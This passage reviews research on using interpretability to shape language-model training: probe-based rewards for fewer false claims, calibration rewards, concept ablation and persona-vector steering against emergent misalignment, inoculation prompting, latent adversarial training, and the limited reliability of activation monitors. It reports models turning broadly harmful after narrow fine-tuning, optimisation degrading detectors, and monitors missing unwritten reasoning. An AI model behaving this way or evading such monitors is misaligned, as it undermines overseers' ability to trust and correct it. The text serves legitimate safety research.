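Optimising against a detector can make it less informative, so the reward probes read the activity of a frozen copy of the original Gemma.

The full system made 58% fewer false statements than the original model. Only 10 of these percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections as Gemma wrote its answer, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The remaining 13 came from resolving the errors themselves. The system chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction.

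Training accounted for less of the reduction than the headline figure suggests, because the original Gemma already achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same error-detecting probes and inserted corrections. The trained model made almost as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so its own improvement did not come just from saying less. Most standard benchmark scores barely changed, although MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

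It is also hard to separate the value of Gemma's features from the value of Gemini's labels. The probes beat Gemma's written judgements by nearly 15 points at choosing the best of 256 corrections, but only the probes were trained on Gemini's labels. A fairer baseline would be a copy of Gemma fine-tuned on the same labels to produce written judgements. The clearest advantage of the probes is cost. Computing rewards for 300 training steps cost about \$3,800 with the probes, compared with an estimated \$344,000 for using Gemini throughout.

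An accurate probe can still be a bad reward. In a student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles and found a simple probe that identified correct solutions almost perfectly. When they added the probe's score to the reward, the model's performance collapsed. A probe's accuracy on existing answers therefore doesn't show that it will be a useful reward as training changes the answers.

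### Why fewer errors need not mean better calibration

Suppose a model makes 100 claims at 90% confidence and 30 are false, so it is overconfident by 20 points. Training might reduce the false claims to 27 but raise the model's confidence to 95%, which would increase its overconfidence to 22 points. If the model instead withdrew 20 of the false claims and kept its confidence at 90%, 70 of the remaining 80 claims would be right and its overconfidence would fall to 2.5 points.

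Prasad and colleagues found that their probes' predicted probabilities closely matched how often the predicted outcome occurred. This calibration matters when the probabilities are used as a reward, and a developer could also show them to users. But the study measured calibration only for the probes, so it doesn't show whether Gemma's own stated confidence became more accurate.

Calibration can also be trained directly, without internal features. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model to state a confidence $q$ with each answer and use the reward

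$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected value of the squared term is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, which is smallest when $q = p$. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right. Damani and colleagues report better calibration with no loss of accuracy, so this is a natural baseline for any method that claims to improve calibration with probes.

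*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino) tested whether sparse autoencoder features could help calibrate a 27-billion-parameter model. The best single feature distinguished things the model knew about from things it didn't with an AUROC of 81.4%, compared with 88.7% for an ordinary probe, but the difference was not statistically significant. AUROC measures only ranking, so a high score would not show that the model was calibrated. Steering with several features did not calibrate the model, as the paper's title indicates.

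### Limiting what a model learns from narrow data

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a language model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This unwanted generalisation, called emergent misalignment, is a failure outside the training distribution and has become a common test for methods that control what a model learns.

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) developed concept ablation fine-tuning for this purpose. They look for directions in the model's activity using a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis, and interpret them by examining the texts that activate them. They remove the unwanted directions from the activity throughout fine-tuning. This reduced misaligned answers about tenfold without harming performance on the training task. One practical drawback, according to Nadaf, is that finding the directions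 requires a model that has already become misaligned.

Nadaf's version avoids this by extracting the directions from the original model. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processes the same answer twice, after instructions that describe the speaker as reckless in one case and careful in the other. Because the answer is identical, the difference in the model's activity reflects the description of the speaker. Removing the resulting directions during fine-tuning on bad advice lowered the rate of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%.

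This is strong evidence that the choice of directions matters, but the random directions probably carried much less of the model's activity, and a stricter control would also match the amount of activity. The intervention also removed the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, which was giving reckless advice. Adherence fell from 90.2% to zero. The method may therefore have removed the model's ability to play a reckless character rather than stopping the behaviour from spreading.

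The choice of features also matters when a similar method modifies a medical model. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) compares blocking sparse autoencoder features related to data artefacts with blocking the same number related to mortality. Blocking the artefact features improved predictions, while blocking the mortality features made them worse. The number of blocked features therefore can't explain the gain. Randomly chosen features would be a more neutral control, though, because removing information about mortality is likely to hurt predictions.

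### Steering with persona vectors

Chen and colleagues add the persona vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the common but incomplete explanation that the vector supplies the trait, so the weights don't need to change to fit the data. Grant and colleagues found that the vector often raised the loss at the strengths that protected the model, so training was also pushing against an excess of the trait.

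The effect of steering depends on what the vector represents. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, training on strongly evil answers gave the model an evil score of 91.7 out of 100. Steering with a vector for evil lowered the score to 33.3. A random vector of the same size left 98% of the trait in place, and a vector for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, left 95%.

But steering isn't very selective. Grant and colleagues rewrote the evil answers in capital letters to see whether a model trained with steering could still learn this harmless habit. Without steering, 99.4% of the model's output was in capitals, compared with 50.8% with steering. Stronger steering removed almost all of the evil trait but blocked the capitals too.

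Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared steering with simpler defences. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of bad code and bad legal, medical and security advice. They measured how far misalignment spread to other questions and how well the model learned the narrow behaviour. The first three columns below are averages over these datasets. The last column comes from a separate experiment that used reinforcement learning to improve a smaller model's accuracy in mathematics, which started at 66.3%.

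| Defence | Reduction in broad misalignment | Narrow behaviour learned, relative to no defence | Incoherent answers | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 18.1% | 90.7% |
| Persona vector | 96.6% | 53% | 4.1% | 38.3% |
| Penalty for departing from the original model's predictions | 91.5% | 49% | 1.3% | 87.7% |
| 5% ordinary data, chosen at random | 87.2% | 99% | 18.5% | 91.3% |
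| 5% ordinary data, selected | 94.3% | 102% | 13.4% | Not tested |
| Instruction to be evil during training | 42.4% | 93% | 14.0% | 91.0% |

The selected data were ordinary question-and-answer pairs to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. Mixing these pairs into the training data prevented almost as much misalignment as steering with the persona vector, and the model still learned the narrow behaviour fully. Even randomly chosen data achieved most of the reduction. Steering gave more coherent answers, but in the mathematics experiment it stopped the model from learning and, at this strength, made it worse. This was presumably because the model had to produce its own solutions with the evil vector added. The misalignment results come from single runs, so small differences may be noise.

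Instructing the model to be evil during training, known as inoculation prompting, changes only the prompt. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) presents it as a simpler alternative to persona vectors. It worked poorly in the 7-billion-parameter model, but Kaczér and colleagues found it effective in a 32-billion-parameter one. Grant and colleagues found that single prompts could prevent traits almost completely, so preventing them does not always require internal features.

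Steering often preserves general ability, but it can still have other side effects. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) steered three models with vectors for hallucination and sycophancy. Varying the steering strength changed MMLU scores by at most 2.1 points. Yet with the hallucination vector, the share of harmful requests that one model answered fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, even though its tendency to hallucinate remained above 77%. The fine-tuning data had made the models refuse less often, so steering may mainly have reversed that effect.

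The effect wasn't always beneficial. With the sycophancy vector, another model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one test and fell slightly on another. Each result comes from a single run. Tang and colleagues did not test random vectors, so it is unclear how much of the change in refusals depended on the particular traits.

### Latent adversarial training

For adversarial prompts, the closest counterpart to adversarial training on images is latent adversarial training, which perturbs the model's internal activity instead of its input. If $f$ stands for the layers before the perturbation and $g$ for those after it, the trainer solves

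$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The steps are the same as in adversarial training on images, except that $y$ is now the desired answer. Perturbing internal activations suits language models because tokens are discrete, so the text itself can't be changed by small continuous amounts. It may also prepare the model for failures that no known prompt triggers.

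*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on image classification, text classification and text generation. It usually improved both robustness to new attacks and performance on clean data compared with ordinary adversarial training. Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) used a targeted version in which the perturbation pushes the model towards a particular harmful response. They report that it resisted adversarial prompts better than a defence called R2D2 and used far less computation.

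The gradient determines these perturbations, so choosing them does not require interpreting the activity they change. Persona-vector steering also perturbs internal activity during training, but it uses a fixed direction with a known meaning and trains on the unwanted answers rather than the desired ones.

Researchers could test whether interpretability adds anything by restricting the perturbations to directions with a known meaning, such as harmful intent, and comparing the results with those from perturbations of the same size along an equal number of random directions.

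### Sparse autoencoder probes and simple baselines

Probes might work better on sparse autoencoder features than on raw activity, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' image experiments when many labels were wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 100 datasets and examined four difficult conditions: little training data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data.

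They compared the sparse autoencoder probes with logistic regression and other standard classifiers trained on the model's ordinary activity. The sparse autoencoder probes did best on some datasets. But adding them to the available methods, then choosing the best method for each dataset by its performance on held-out data, did not consistently improve results. This test is useful because it measures how much a developer would gain from having the autoencoder, rather than whether its probes sometimes do best.

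The results may differ from the image experiments because of the baseline. Zhang and colleagues compared different features using the same kind of classifier, while Kantamneni and colleagues tried several well-tuned classifiers on the ordinary features. Regularising an ordinary probe may provide much of the protection that sparsity gives. An autoencoder also reconstructs activity imperfectly, so its features may lack information that an ordinary probe can use.

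Sparse autoencoders can still be useful for training because their features can help a researcher recognise an unwanted concept without labelled examples, as in concept ablation fine-tuning. But when labels are available, an ordinary probe is the baseline they need to outperform.

### Current reliability

Developers already use some of these tools to monitor models. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved from trying to explain neural networks completely towards safety work that can help within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. It regards better monitors as urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The UK's AI Security Institute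 likewise writes in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced one way to translate a language model's internal activity into text. One model describes the activity in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so when the researchers used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6, they checked its findings with independent methods. An auditor can check a few surprising descriptions this way, but a training process that used the descriptions as rewards would act on thousands that nobody had checked.
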